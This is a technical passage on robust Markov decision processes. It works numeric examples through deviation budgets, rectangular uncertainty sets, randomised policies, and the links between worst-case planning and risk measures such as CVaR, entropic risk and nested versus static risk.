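In Mannor and colleagues' model, the planner also keeps track of a deviation budget $D$. The probabilities can leave their nominal values at most $D$ times, and each time they can take any value in the local uncertainty set. With a budget of zero, the planner treats the nominal probabilities as exact. If the budget is as large as the number of stages, the uncertainty set is rectangular again.

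For the five-stage project, each deviation replaces one factor of 0.95 with 0.90.

| Stages that may be bad | Worst-case value | Choice against a sure 65 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.4 | project |
| 1 | 73.3 | project |
| 2 | 69.4 | project |
| 3 | 65.8 | project |
| 4 | 62.3 | sure payment |
| 5 | 59.0 | sure payment |

A planner can choose the budget from a rough idea of how often things go wrong. Suppose each stage has an independent 10% chance of going badly. All five would go badly only once in 100,000 projects. Mannor and colleagues prove a general upper bound on the number of deviations, which is 3.5 here at 95% confidence, so a budget of three is enough. The bound is loose for such a short project, and a direct calculation shows that a budget of two already covers about 99% of cases. The planner starts the project with either budget, but these guarantees would not hold if one cause could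 spoil several stages together.

To compute the best policy, the planner adds the remaining budget $d$ to the description of the state. Write $q_p(s,a,d)$ for the average reward from taking action $a$ under probabilities $p$ and then continuing with budget $d$, and $p_0$ for the nominal probabilities. Without discounting, the equation becomes

$$v(s,d) = \max_a \; \min\Big\{\, q_{p_0}(s,a,d),\;\; \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{sa}} q_p(s,a,d-1) \Big\}$$

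and once $d$ reaches zero only the nominal term is left. At each step Nature either leaves the probabilities alone and keeps its budget, or changes them and has one fewer change to make later.

With one stage left and one deviation available, Nature uses the deviation and the project is worth 90. With two stages left, Nature can use it now, which makes the project worth 0.90 × 95, or save it for the last stage, which makes the project worth 0.95 × 90. Both equal 85.5, so the timing doesn't matter in this project. Working back to the start in the same way gives a value of 73.3.

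This works because the enlarged problem is rectangular, meaning that Nature's options at each step depend only on the current state, which now includes the remaining budget. But the planner now has to know the remaining budget, so it must detect each deviation after it happens.

In the five-stage project, the planner couldn't tell whether the one bad stage had passed, because a success looks the same whether its chance was 0.95 or 0.90. This doesn't matter if the only decision comes at the start. But suppose that after the first stage succeeds, someone offers the planner 79 to stop. If the bad stage is still to come, the rest of the project is worth 77.2 and the planner should accept. If the first stage was the bad one, the rest is worth 81.5 and the planner should carry on.

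Mannor and colleagues describe two situations where a planner can tell that something has deviated from the nominal model. Sometimes there is an outside signal, such as a storm on a helicopter's route or a stock market crash. In other cases, the outcome itself would be almost impossible under the nominal model. In their simulation, which is of the second type, a shop that expects 10 customers a day and can stock 20 items occasionally gets a rush of 20 customers at once. Over 100 days, the policy with a well-chosen budget, such as the expected number of rushes, did about as well as the best policy for a planner that knew how likely a rush was. It did better than ignoring rushes or preparing for one every day.

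However, the proverb is a questionable guide to planning after a deviation. A planner with a budget of one treats everything after the first storm as safe. But one storm is no reason to expect fewer later if storms are independent, and it is a reason to expect more if they tend to cluster. The budget makes most sense as a limit on the total number of storms, set with some margin.

Mannor and colleagues also study a version where Nature fixes the bad states in advance and the planner never learns which they are. This can be less pessimistic. Suppose a fair coin toss sends the agent to one of two states, each offering 100 with chance 0.95, and Nature can make one state bad, which lowers its value from 95 to 90. If Nature can wait for the toss, it picks the state the agent reaches, and the value of the gamble is 90. If Nature has to choose beforehand, the agent reaches the bad state only half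 the time, and the value is 92.5.

But this version is again hard to solve. It is NP-hard even if the uncertainty in each state is just a line between two models, unless only the rewards are uncertain.

Real errors are also often small and frequent, which a simple count of deviations handles badly. Mannor and colleagues offer a version where a partial deviation uses part of the budget. With a budget of one for the whole project, Nature could lower every stage's chance by 0.01 instead of one stage's by 0.05. The two give nearly the same result here (73.4 and 73.3). The planner then has to track a budget that can take any value, so it rounds the budget to a grid and finds an approximate solution.

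The same authors later generalised the idea to k-rectangular sets. A set is k-rectangular if, whatever has happened so far, the set of models Nature can still choose for the remaining states is one of at most $k$ possibilities. An s-rectangular set has $k=1$, because earlier choices never affect later ones. A budget of $D$ deviations has $k=D+1$, with one set for each number of deviations that could remain.

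If the weather's $p$ in the two-day job can only be 0.35 or 0.65, then $k=2$, because the first day's chance determines the second day's. A planner that keeps track of which value applies gets the correct worst case of 22.75. If $p$ can be anything in between, there are infinitely many possible sets, and the method works only with some rounding. Even when $k$ is finite, the planner has to know which set it is in, and computation grows with $k$. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang note that researchers had studied k-rectangular sets only for problems with a fixed number of steps.

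### Mixing two gambles

Links between actions can matter even when there is only one step. Suppose we add a third option to the sure 40 and the original gamble, which pays 100 with chance $p$. The new option is the opposite bet, which pays 100 with chance $1-p$. Each gamble has a worst-case value of 35 on its own, but a fair coin toss between them is worth 50 for every $p$, as with the two bets on Ellsberg's urn. The mix therefore beats the sure 40 even though neither gamble does. Any mix that gives each gamble a chance of more than one sixth also has a worst-case value above 40.

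An s-rectangular set allows this because Nature must pick one $p$ for the state, which fixes the chances of both gambles. In an sa-rectangular set, Nature picks each gamble's chance separately, so both can be 0.35 at once. The mix is then worth 35, so the planner takes the sure 40.

The s-rectangular version of the robust Bellman equation shows where the difference comes from:

$$v(s) = \max_{\pi(s)} \; \min_{P_s \in \mathcal{P}_s} \; \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} P_s(s' \mid a)\left[r(s,a,s') + \gamma v(s')\right]$$

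The planner first chooses $\pi(s)$, the probabilities with which it will take each action. Nature then chooses $P_s$, one model covering all the actions in that state, before the planner draws its action. With an sa-rectangular set, Nature can minimise each action's value separately, so the worst-case value of a mix is the weighted average of the actions' worst-case values. That average can't exceed the highest of those values, so randomising gains nothing.

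Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) developed the theory of s-rectangular sets in the journal version of their 2010 paper on confidence regions. Others, including Yann Le Tallec in a 2007 thesis, had worked with similar sets. If the set is convex and closed, some optimal policy depends only on the current state, but every optimal policy may have to randomise. For years this made s-rectangular problems slow to solve. Algorithms by Ho and colleagues now solve several common types orders of magnitude faster than commercial software, and often almost as fast as ordinary MDPs.

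Their sets limit the total error across all the actions in a state, so mixing can help even when the gambles aren't exact opposites. Suppose two unrelated gambles each pay 100 with an estimated chance of one half, and their errors can add up to at most 0.15. The worst case for either gamble alone is 35, but they can't both fall that far at once. An even mix loses at most 7.5, so it is worth at least 42.5, which beats the sure 40. With three such gambles, an even mix is worth at least 45.

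Grand-Clément's notes prove that the planner never needs to mix more than $d+1$ actions, where $d$ is the number of dimensions in which the state's probabilities can vary. With a single unknown $p$, two actions are enough.

The mix is safe only if nobody can change the odds after seeing the coin toss. If $p$ describes the weather or the balls in an urn, the toss can't affect it, and the even mix wins half the time whatever $p$ is. If a rival can change the odds after the toss, each gamble is worth 35 again and the sure option is better. Mixing actions within a state also doesn't help with the five-stage project, where the uncertainty is about successive stages, because an s-rectangular set still allows every stage to be at 0.90.

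Grand-Clément also points out that leaving part of a decision, such as a patient's treatment, to a random number generator may be hard to justify. But under a deviation budget, refusing to randomise can greatly lower the worst-case reward. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke, 2024) gives an example with two actions where Nature can reduce only one reward to zero. An even mix earns one half in the worst case, while always taking the same action earns nothing.

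The best policy that never randomises is also harder to find than the best randomised one. Wu and colleagues prove that finding it is NP-hard even with two stages and only one reward that can deviate, whereas the best randomised policy is easy to compute when only the rewards are uncertain. If the probabilities are uncertain and two of them can deviate, it is NP-hard even to tell whether any policy that never randomises can guarantee more than zero.

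## Is a worst-case planner the same as a risk-averse one?

A robust planner that takes the sure 40 behaves just like a risk-averse one, and the two often do the same calculation, but their reasons differ. The robust planner turns down the gamble because the chance of winning might be as low as 0.35. A risk-averse planner might turn it down even with a known chance of exactly one half, because it gives extra weight to bad outcomes.

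### Averaging over the bad outcomes

A risk-averse planner scores each action with a risk measure and picks the one with the highest score. Much of the literature scores losses instead of rewards, which reverses the signs. One popular measure is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average reward over a chosen fraction of outcomes at the bottom of the distribution, such as the worst 5%.

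Take the running example with a known chance of one half, and a planner that looks at the worst 80% of outcomes. Losses fill 50 of those 80 percentage points and wins fill the other 30, so the gamble's CVaR is 100 × 30/80 = 37.5, and the planner takes the 40. For any fraction $\alpha$ of at least one half,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = 100 \times \frac{\alpha - 0.5}{\alpha}.$$

The gamble's CVaR equals 40 when $\alpha$ is 5/6, so the planner chooses the sure option whenever it averages over less than the worst 83% of outcomes. At $\alpha = 1$, CVaR is the plain average. When $\alpha$ is one half or below, CVaR includes only losses, so the gamble is worth 0.

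CVaR is a coherent risk measure. Grand-Clément's notes, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, define this class by four conditions. If one reward is at least as large as another in every outcome, its score must be at least as high. Adding a fixed amount to the reward in every outcome must add the same amount to the score. Multiplying the reward in every outcome by a positive number must multiply the score by that number. A weighted average of two rewards, such as half the payout from each of two gambles, must score at least as high as the same weighted average of their scores.

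None of these conditions mentions doubt about the model. Yet for every coherent risk measure $\rho$ there is a closed, convex set $\mathcal{Q}$ of probability models such that

$$\rho(X) = \min_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{E}_q[X]$$

for every random reward $X$. This is the dual representation, and it has the same form as the robust value of a single choice. It works in the other direction too. Taking the lowest average over any such set of models satisfies all four conditions, so a robust planner facing a single choice is always maximising some coherent risk measure.

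For CVaR, $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every model in which no outcome has more than $1/\alpha$ times its nominal probability. When $\alpha$ is 5/6, the limit is 1.2 times, so the chance of losing can rise from 0.5 to 0.6 and the chance of winning can fall to 0.4, the break-even point. When $\alpha$ is about 0.77, the chance of losing can rise to 0.65 and the gamble is worth 35, the same as its robust value in the running example.

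The entropic value at risk, or EVaR, corresponds to another familiar set $\mathcal{Q}$, a KL ball of radius $-\ln \alpha$ around the nominal model. The running example's switch point of 0.0201 nats corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 0.98. Here $\alpha$ is not a fraction of outcomes, and EVaR is more cautious than CVaR at that level, where CVaR still values the gamble at about 49.

Two planners can agree on the running example and disagree elsewhere. In the earlier choice between a sure 89 and a gamble that pays 100 with an estimated chance of 0.99, a planner using CVaR at 0.77 raises the chance of losing only from 0.01 to 0.013, so it values the gamble at 98.7 and accepts. A robust planner that allows an error of 0.15 in any chance values the gamble at 84 and declines. Both planners use coherent risk measures, but they have different sets of models.

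### Exponential utility

An older way to express dislike of risk is to convert each reward into utility before averaging. *Risk-sensitive Markov decision processes* (Howard and Matheson, 1972) applied this idea to MDPs with an exponential function, which gives a reward of $x$ the utility $-e^{-\lambda x}$. If $\lambda$ is positive, each extra unit of reward adds less utility than the one before, so a possible win makes up for less of a possible loss.

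It is easier to read the result as a certainty equivalent, the fixed amount that the planner values exactly as much as the gamble. For exponential utility this is the entropic risk measure,

$$\mathrm{ERM}_\lambda(X) = -\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\lambda X}\right].$$

With a known chance of one half, the gamble's certainty equivalent falls to 40 when $\lambda$ reaches about 0.0082, and the planner takes the sure option for any larger $\lambda$. For small $\lambda$, the certainty equivalent is close to the average minus $\lambda/2$ times the variance. The gamble's variance is 2,500, so this approximation gives roughly $50 - 1250\lambda$, which reaches 40 at nearly the same point, 0.008.

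Reversing the sign of the coefficient makes the planner seek risk. At $\lambda = -0.0082$, the gamble is worth about 60, so the planner would choose it over a guaranteed 55. As $\lambda$ approaches zero from either side, the measure approaches the plain average. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the gamble's value falls to that of its worst outcome, which is Heger's rule.

This measure has a worst-case form as well, but with a penalty in place of a boundary around the set:

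$$\mathrm{ERM}_\lambda(X) = \min_q \left\{ \mathbb{E}_q[X] + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) \right\}.$$

Nature can pick any model $q$ whose outcomes are all possible under the nominal model $p$, but the formula adds a penalty that grows as $q$ moves away from $p$. At the switch point, the minimising model gives a chance of winning of about 0.305. The gamble's average under that model is 30.5, and the penalty of 9.5 brings the total to 40. If the sign of the coefficient is reversed, the minimum becomes a maximum, and the planner acts as if the chance of winning were about 0.695. The average is then 69.5, and subtracting the same penalty leaves 60.

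The entropic measure is not coherent, because it breaks the condition on multiplying payments. With $\lambda$ at 0.006, the gamble is worth 42.6, so the planner prefers it to the sure 40. If every payment doubles, the gamble is worth 71.6 and the planner takes the sure 80. A robust planner with a fixed uncertainty set over the chances makes the same choice before and after the doubling, so such a set can't explain caution that grows with the stakes.

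### Static and nested risk

When a problem has several steps, a planner can apply a risk measure in two ways. Static risk applies it once, to the total reward. Nested risk applies it at every step, working backwards from the last, to the immediate reward plus the value of whatever follows. The average gives the same result either way, but most other measures don't.

For example, a project pays 100 if two stages both succeed, each with a known chance of 0.9, and the planner uses CVaR at one half. The whole project succeeds with chance 0.81, so the worst half of its outcomes contains 19 percentage points of failures and 31 of successes. Its static CVaR is therefore 100 × 31/50 = 62. Nested CVaR evaluates the last stage first. The worst half of that stage's outcomes contains 10 points of failures and 40 of successes, which makes it worth 80. The first stage then offers a 0.9 chance of reaching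 that 80, and the same calculation gives 80 × 40/50 = 64. If the alternative is a sure 63, the static planner takes it, whereas the nested planner starts the project.

Nested risk is the version that matches the robust Bellman equation. *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes* (Osogami, 2012) proves that minimising a nested CVaR is equivalent to minimising worst-case expected cost when each transition probability can rise to at most $1/\alpha$ times its nominal value. "Equivalent" means that the two problems have the same best action in every state. The theorem covers a finite number of steps and assumes that the state and action fix the immediate cost. If that cost is random, the equivalence still holds provided the planner applies the risk measure to it separately. Osogami also extends the result from CVaR to weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels.

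The five-stage project in the previous section is an example of this. The robust planner let each stage's chance of failure double from 0.05 to 0.10 and got a value of 59.0. That is exactly the project's nested CVaR at level one half, so a risk-averse planner who fully trusted the 0.95 chance of success could have reached the same value.

Osogami proves a similar result for exponential utility, with a KL penalty at each step instead of a limit on the probabilities. (The paper multiplies the penalty by the coefficient, but it should divide, as in the formula above.) *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (Zhang, Hu and Li, 2023) covers the general case, with discounting and no last step. In a "soft" robust MDP, Nature can choose any transition model at each step but pays a penalty for leaving the nominal one. If that penalty is the one in the risk measure's dual form, every policy that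 depends only on the current state has the same value in the soft robust problem as in the risk-sensitive one. An ordinary robust MDP is the special case where the penalty is zero inside the uncertainty set and infinite outside it.

Zhang and colleagues' result depends on how the planner treats its own randomisation. If a policy randomises, they apply the risk measure to each action separately and then take a plain average over the actions, so the randomisation itself doesn't count as a risk. An older definition includes randomisation in the risk measure, which makes the corresponding uncertainty set depend on the policy. The two definitions agree for policies that never randomise. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR*, also leave randomisation out of the risk measure, partly because a learning agent that treats its own experiments as risky may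 explore too little.

Static CVaR has a worst-case form too, but its uncertainty set isn't rectangular. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) describe an adversary that multiplies each transition probability by a factor, where the product of the factors along any course of events must not exceed $1/\alpha$. They prove that the worst-case expected cost under this budget is exactly the static CVaR. The budget resembles the one Mannor and colleagues placed on the number of deviations, since in both cases the worst can't happen at every step. Grand-Clément's notes add that the adversary's probabilities may in general need to depend on the whole history.

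In the two-stage project, with $\alpha$ at one half, the product can be at most 2. Nature doubles the first stage's chance of failure to 0.2, which lowers its chance of success from 0.9 to 0.8, a factor of about 0.89. If the first stage succeeds, Nature's remaining budget is 2 divided by that factor, or 2.25, so it can multiply the second stage's chance of failure by 2.25. The chances of success are then 0.8 and 0.775, which gives 62. The nested version never allows a factor above 2, so the chances are 0.8 and 0.8, which gives 64.

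How conservative nested risk is depends on the problem, though Chow and colleagues, among others, call it very conservative. In any project where all the stages must succeed, nested CVaR is at least as high as static CVaR. The five-stage project, for example, has a nested value of 59.0 and a static value of 54.8. Nested CVaR is lower when good luck at one step can make up for bad luck at another. Suppose two independent bets each pay 50 with probability one half. Their nested CVaR at level one half is 0, because each bet's worst half contains only losses. The static CVaR of their total is 25, because both bets lose only a quarter of the time.

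Under stricter conditions, a rectangular robust problem amounts to minimising one coherent risk measure of the total cost. Bäuerle and Glauner (2020) prove this in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and Their Connection to Risk Measures* for problems where the state is a single number and an independent random disturbance moves it at each step. Higher states must cost more, and a larger disturbance must raise the state whatever the planner does. The uncertainty set must also meet some technical conditions, including having a most extreme member in a certain sense. One altered distribution of the disturbances is then the worst for every policy, so the robust problem becomes an ordinary MDP under that distribution.

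In a related example of theirs, the owner of a wind turbine promises an amount of energy for the next period and pays a penalty for any shortage that the battery can't cover. Less wind is worse whatever the owner has promised, so if one plausible distribution has the least wind, the owner can plan with that one alone. A planner choosing between the running example's gamble and the opposite bet can't do this, because the two bets have different worst models.

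### Plans that don't last

A planner is time-consistent if it never abandons its plan just because time has passed. A planner using static CVaR can be time-inconsistent if it recalculates along the way. Suppose that in the two-stage project, a buyer will offer 79 after the first success. Before the project starts, planning to sell brings 79 with chance 0.9, which has a CVaR at one half of 63.2, while planning to carry on has a CVaR of 62. The planner therefore turns down a sure 63 and starts the project, intending to sell.

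Then the first stage succeeds. If the planner now calculates the CVaR of the remaining reward at level one half, continuing is worth 80, so it refuses the 79. It has given up a sure 63 and ended up following a plan that it had valued at 62.

The planner can avoid this by adjusting its risk level as it goes. In Pflug and Pichler's decomposition, it multiplies the level by the same factors that Nature applied to the probabilities. After the first success, the level falls from 0.5 to about 0.44. Carrying on is then worth 77.5, so the planner sells as intended.

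Nested risk is time-consistent because each value already takes the later choices into account. The drawback is that a project's value depends on when the uncertainty resolves. A single draw with a 0.81 chance of a reward of 100 has the same reward distribution as the two-stage project, yet nested CVaR values the draw at 62 and the project at 64. A measure is law-invariant if it depends only on the distribution. According to Grand-Clément's notes, under fairly general assumptions only the entropic measure is both time-consistent and law-invariant, counting the plain average and the worst outcome as its two extremes. Only those two extremes are also coherent.

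The same problem led economists to rectangular sets. As Bäuerle and Glauner recount, Epstein and Schneider asked in 2003 how ambiguity aversion could apply to choices over time. They also took a minimum over a set of probability models, but the set had to be rectangular for the preferences to be time-consistent.

### A popular method that fails

Chow and colleagues also designed an algorithm that uses the changing risk level. It adds the level to the state and finds the best action for every combination of state and level. Several other groups adopted the method, and one applied it to motion planning for automated vehicles. But Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the method can give the wrong value and policy, however finely it divides the risk levels.

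A small example shows that the mistake lies in the order of moves. A fair coin is flipped. On tails, the planner receives 60. On heads, it chooses between the usual 40 and the usual gamble, which has a known one-half chance of winning. The planner maximises static CVaR at one half. If it plans to take the 40, the worst half of its outcomes are all 40s, so the plan is worth 40. If it plans to gamble, the worst half is split equally between 0s and 60s, so the plan is worth 30. Randomising between the two gives a value between 30 and 40, so the best possible value is 40.

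The algorithm lets Nature set the probability of heads first and then picks the best reply. If Nature makes heads certain, the remaining risk level is 1 and the planner gambles, for an average of 50. If Nature leaves heads at one half, the planner takes the 40, and the average of 40 and 60 is again 50. Nature's best choice is to set the probability of heads to 5/6, which makes both replies worth 40 and the total 43.3. A planner that trusted this figure would turn down a sure 42 for something worth 40 at best. The figure is too high because the algorithm lets the planner reply to Nature's choice, while a real planner has to fix its policy before it knows which model is the worst.

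The decomposition is still correct for evaluating one fixed policy, so the equivalence between static CVaR and an error budget still holds. Hau and colleagues found that a similar method for EVaR was wrong even for a fixed policy. Their corrected version works for evaluating a fixed policy but still fails when used to choose one. A decomposition does work for value at risk, which is a quantile of the reward rather than an average of the outcomes below it.

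A more reliable approach starts from another formula for CVaR:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \max_{\eta} \left\{ \eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(\eta - X,\, 0)\right] \right\}.$$

The planner picks a target $\eta$, divides its average shortfall from that target by $\alpha$, and subtracts the result from $\eta$. In the coin example with a target of 60, taking the 40 on heads leaves a shortfall of 20 half the time. The average shortfall is therefore 10, which becomes 20 when divided by one half, so the plan is worth 40. Gambling on heads gives 30, and no target gives either plan a value above its true one. For a fixed target, the planner minimises an ordinary average, so dynamic programming works as long as the state includes the reward collected so far. Bäuerle and Ott introduced this method in 2011, and the error that Hau and colleagues found doesn't affect it.

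*Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) addresses two practical problems with the old version. All the information about the shortfall arrives at the end, so a learning program gets little feedback before then. In problems without a last step, repeated sweeps from any bounded starting guess also lead to values of zero everywhere, which are useless. The new version credits each step with the amount by which its reward narrows the gap to the target. Each sweep then multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor, so the values approach the right answer from any bounded guess. The planner still has to round the gap to a grid, but the paper bounds the resulting error.

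Muni and colleagues also describe a 2026 method by Kim and Min that learns both the value in the tail and the probability of the tail, but works only for a fixed number of steps. Muni and colleagues report that Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, likewise found that the older method doesn't recover the best policy.

### Telling the two attitudes apart

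A planner that refuses the gamble once could be averse to ambiguity or to risk. To tell which, an observer has to change what the planner knows. If the planner knows that the chance of winning is exactly one half, it accepts the gamble if it is only ambiguity-averse, whereas a planner that uses CVaR at 0.77 still values the gamble at 35 and takes the guaranteed 40.

Ellsberg's urns provide the same test in a single sitting. CVaR, EVaR and the entropic measure are all law-invariant, meaning they depend only on the distribution of rewards under a single nominal model. If the best estimate for urn B is an even mix, that distribution is the same for both urns, so these measures can't express an ambiguity-averse preference for urn A. A robust planner has a reason to prefer urn A because its set contains many models of urn B and only one of urn A. The dual representation still covers this case,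 since a coherent risk measure doesn't have to be law-invariant.

A planner can also have both attitudes at once. Han, He and Liu (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, use an inner risk measure for chance and an outer one for uncertainty about the model. Their example is a policymaker who wants to raise the average income of the poorest 5% but doesn't know the exact distribution of incomes. The policymaker could merge both kinds of uncertainty into one distribution and take its CVaR at 0.05, or could calculate the average income of the poorest 5% under each plausible distribution and then average over the worst half of those averages. Han and colleagues prefer the second approach, which protects the poorest even where the policymaker's knowledge is least accurate.

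The same two layers can apply to the running example. Suppose the chance of winning is either 0.35 or 0.65, and the planner considers both equally likely. The planner can be cautious about the model by averaging over the worst half of the models, which here is just the 0.35 model, and cautious about chance by using CVaR at 0.77 within each model.

| Planner is cautious about | Chance known to be 0.5 | Chance is 0.35 or 0.65 |
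|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 (gamble) | 50 (gamble) |
| The model | 50 (gamble) | 35 (sure option) |
| Chance | 35 (sure option) | 35 (sure option) |
| Both | 35 (sure option) | 15.5 (sure option) |

In the right-hand column, caution about the model and caution about chance give not only the same choice but the same value.

The two planners also respond differently to more data. After 400 plays, half of them successful, the robust planner gambles, but the CVaR planner keeps taking the 40 because its estimate of the success probability is still one half. An engineer could imitate the robust planner with CVaR only by raising the level as the data came in, from 0.77 to about 0.91 in this case.

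The two planners can choose differently if each must decide in advance whether to take the sure 40 a hundred times or gamble a hundred times. The risk-averse planner knows the chance of winning is one half, so over a hundred gambles it expects the wins and losses to largely cancel out. Its static CVaR at 0.77 for the total is about 4,800, well above the sure 4,000, so it now gambles. The robust planner is uncertain about a single chance of winning that applies to every play, and repetition does not reduce that uncertainty. It values the hundred gambles at 3,500 and takes the sure 4,000. The choices differ only if the risk-averse planner evaluates the total, because nested CVaR would also value the hundred gambles at 3,500.

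## Can worst-case planning prefer the gamble?

A robust planner picks the option with the higher worst-case value. In most of the examples so far, that was the sure option, because only the gamble's odds were uncertain. If the uncertainty is elsewhere, the same rule can pick the more random option.

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022) give a small example in *Online Policy Optimization for Robust MDP*. One action probably leads to a good state worth 1, and otherwise to a bad state worth −1. The other action is an even bet between the two states. Suppose the first action's estimated chance of success is 0.6, but it could be as low as 0.45. Its average value is then 0.2 on the best estimate and −0.1 in the worst case, while the even bet averages 0. The robust planner therefore takes the even bet, even though its outcome is more random. This result depends on the even bet's odds being fixed. If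 both actions' odds could shift separately by the same amount, the first action would stay ahead.

### A doubtful guarantee

Suppose the sure 40 is only a promise, and the chance that the other party pays is somewhere between 0.8 and 1. In the worst case, the promise is worth 32 and the gamble is still worth 35, so the robust planner gambles. It would accept the promise only if the lowest possible chance of payment were at least 0.875.

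An ordinary planner would gamble here too, so doubt about the promise only cancels the effect of caution about the gamble. For the robust planner to gamble when the ordinary planner would not, the promise must be worth more than the gamble on the best estimate. Suppose the promise is for 52, the best estimate is that payment is certain, and 400 past plays have raised the gamble's worst-case value to 45. The ordinary planner takes the promise, because 52 is more than the gamble's estimated value of 50. The robust planner gambles, because the promise's worst-case value is 0.8 × 52 = 41.6, which is less than 45.

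This works only if the doubt is specific to the promise. If the same unreliable person also pays out the gamble's winnings, the gamble's worst-case value falls from 35 to 28, and the robust planner chooses the promised 40 again.

A long enough record of payment can make the robust planner prefer the guarantee again. If the other party has paid 10 times out of 10, the exact 95% interval for the chance of payment has a lower bound of about 0.69, which is still too low. After 28 payments without a default, the lower bound is about 0.877, and the planner prefers the promised 40 to the original gamble.

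A planner may give no weight to a guarantee that its data doesn't include. This can happen in offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns only from past data. According to *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), one classic kind of pessimism amounts to giving the lowest possible reward to every action that the data doesn't contain. A program that did this would choose a well-recorded gamble over a guaranteed payment that nobody had tried. The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) is less extreme. It collects world-models, starting with the most probable, until they cover, say, 95% of its belief, and then plans for the worst of them. It too should lean towards whatever it knows well, which could be a gamble.

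The planner may also know that one action has a guaranteed reward without knowing which one, as in an example from Grand-Clément's notes, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. If one of two actions is certain to yield 100 and the other yields nothing, choosing between them by coin toss gives an expected reward of 50 whichever action yields the 100. The toss hedges here just as it does between opposite bets, and a robust planner would choose it over a sure 40.

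### A long safe route

Suppose a prize of 100 lies across a river. The way round takes ten steps. The planner's best estimate is that every step is fully reliable, but each could fail up to 2% of the time. A direct crossing takes one step and succeeds with a well-measured probability of 0.9. Any failure ends the trip with no reward, and there is no discounting.

The ordinary planner values the way round at 100 and the crossing at 90, so it goes round. The robust planner values the way round at only $100 \times 0.98^{10}$, or 81.7, so it takes the crossing. It takes the crossing whenever the possible failure rate exceeds about 1.05% per step.

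Heger's worst-outcome rule picks the way round instead if the planner trusts its best estimates, because under those estimates only the crossing can fail. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) describes that rule as focused exclusively on avoiding risk. That description doesn't fit worst-model planning, which here accepts a known 10% risk on the crossing to avoid ten small unknown risks on the way round.

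A general result lies behind this example. Suppose the planner uses the contamination set from earlier at every step, so that anything at all may happen with chance $R$ whatever the agent does. The robust Bellman equation is then

$$v(s) = \max_a \left\{ r(s,a) + \gamma(1-R)\,\mathbb{E}\left[v(s')\right] \right\} + \gamma R \min_{s'} v(s')$$

where the average is over the nominal model. The last term is the same for every action, so it can't affect the choice. What remains is the equation of an ordinary planner with a discount factor of $\gamma(1-R)$ instead of $\gamma$. *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (2022) proves that the two planners have the same best policy, and treats this as a sign that such sets have limited uses.

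Assuming that an unspecified disaster could happen at every step therefore has the same effect as giving less weight to later rewards. If the 2% applies to the crossing as well, the crossing is worth 88.2, which is still more than the way round. Conversely, *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that lowering the discount factor is equivalent to being pessimistic over a set of models. But the lower factor is only for choosing a policy. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) advises keeping the original factor for setting constraints and testing the chosen policy.

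Route planners can show the same reversal. *Robust Adaptive Routing Under Uncertainty* (2014) studies travellers with a time or cost budget. Under certain conditions, once a traveller has used enough of the budget, the best robust policy follows the path with the lowest worst-case average cost. It would then choose a ferry known to average 60 minutes over ten streets that each take 5 minutes on the best estimate but could average 7.

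As with the five-stage project, whether the caution is sensible depends on where the 2% comes from. Suppose the planner has gone round the river 183 times without a failure. An exact 95% interval for each step then starts at about 0.98, which makes the ten-step way round worth 81.7 in the worst case. But from the same trips the planner can also conclude directly, with the same confidence, that the whole route succeeds at least 98% of the time. It would choose the crossing only because it treated the ten steps separately. The planner also goes round if at most five steps can be bad, because the way round is then worth 90.4. The case for crossing is much stronger if conditions may have changed since those trips, because a single change could affect every step.

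### Disturbances at every step

In the contamination set, disaster can strike anywhere. Action-robust planning limits the damage to what the agent's own moves could do. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, suppose that the agent loses control at each step with chance $\alpha$, and that an adversary then makes the worst move available. They prove that this is a robust MDP with a particular rectangular set. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, write the value of a state as

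$$V(s) = (1-\alpha)\max_a Q(s,a) + \alpha \min_b Q(s,b)$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ now and continuing under the same threat.

In a one-off choice, this kind of caution does not change what the planner picks. With a known chance of one half, the gamble is worth 50 and the sure option 40. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, trying to gamble yields 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 40 = 49. Trying to take the sure option yields 40, because the adversary has nothing worse to switch to. The planner therefore gambles, as it would for any $\alpha$ below 1.

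The threat matters over several steps because some places leave less room for a bad move. Suppose one route to the prize runs along a ledge for ten steps, where any wrong move means a fall. A detour takes twelve steps but stays one move further from the edge, so the agent falls only if it loses control twice in a row. Under the best estimate, both routes are fully reliable.

| What may go wrong at each step | Ledge | Detour |
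|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 |
| Anything, with chance 2% | 81.7 | 78.5 |
| The worst available move, with chance 2% | 81.7 | 99.5 |

The contamination planner takes the ledge because it is shorter, while the action-robust planner takes the detour. A planner with a KL ball would value both routes at 100, because the ball excludes failures that are impossible under the nominal model. Whether a route counts as safe therefore depends on the designer's uncertainty set as much as on the route itself.

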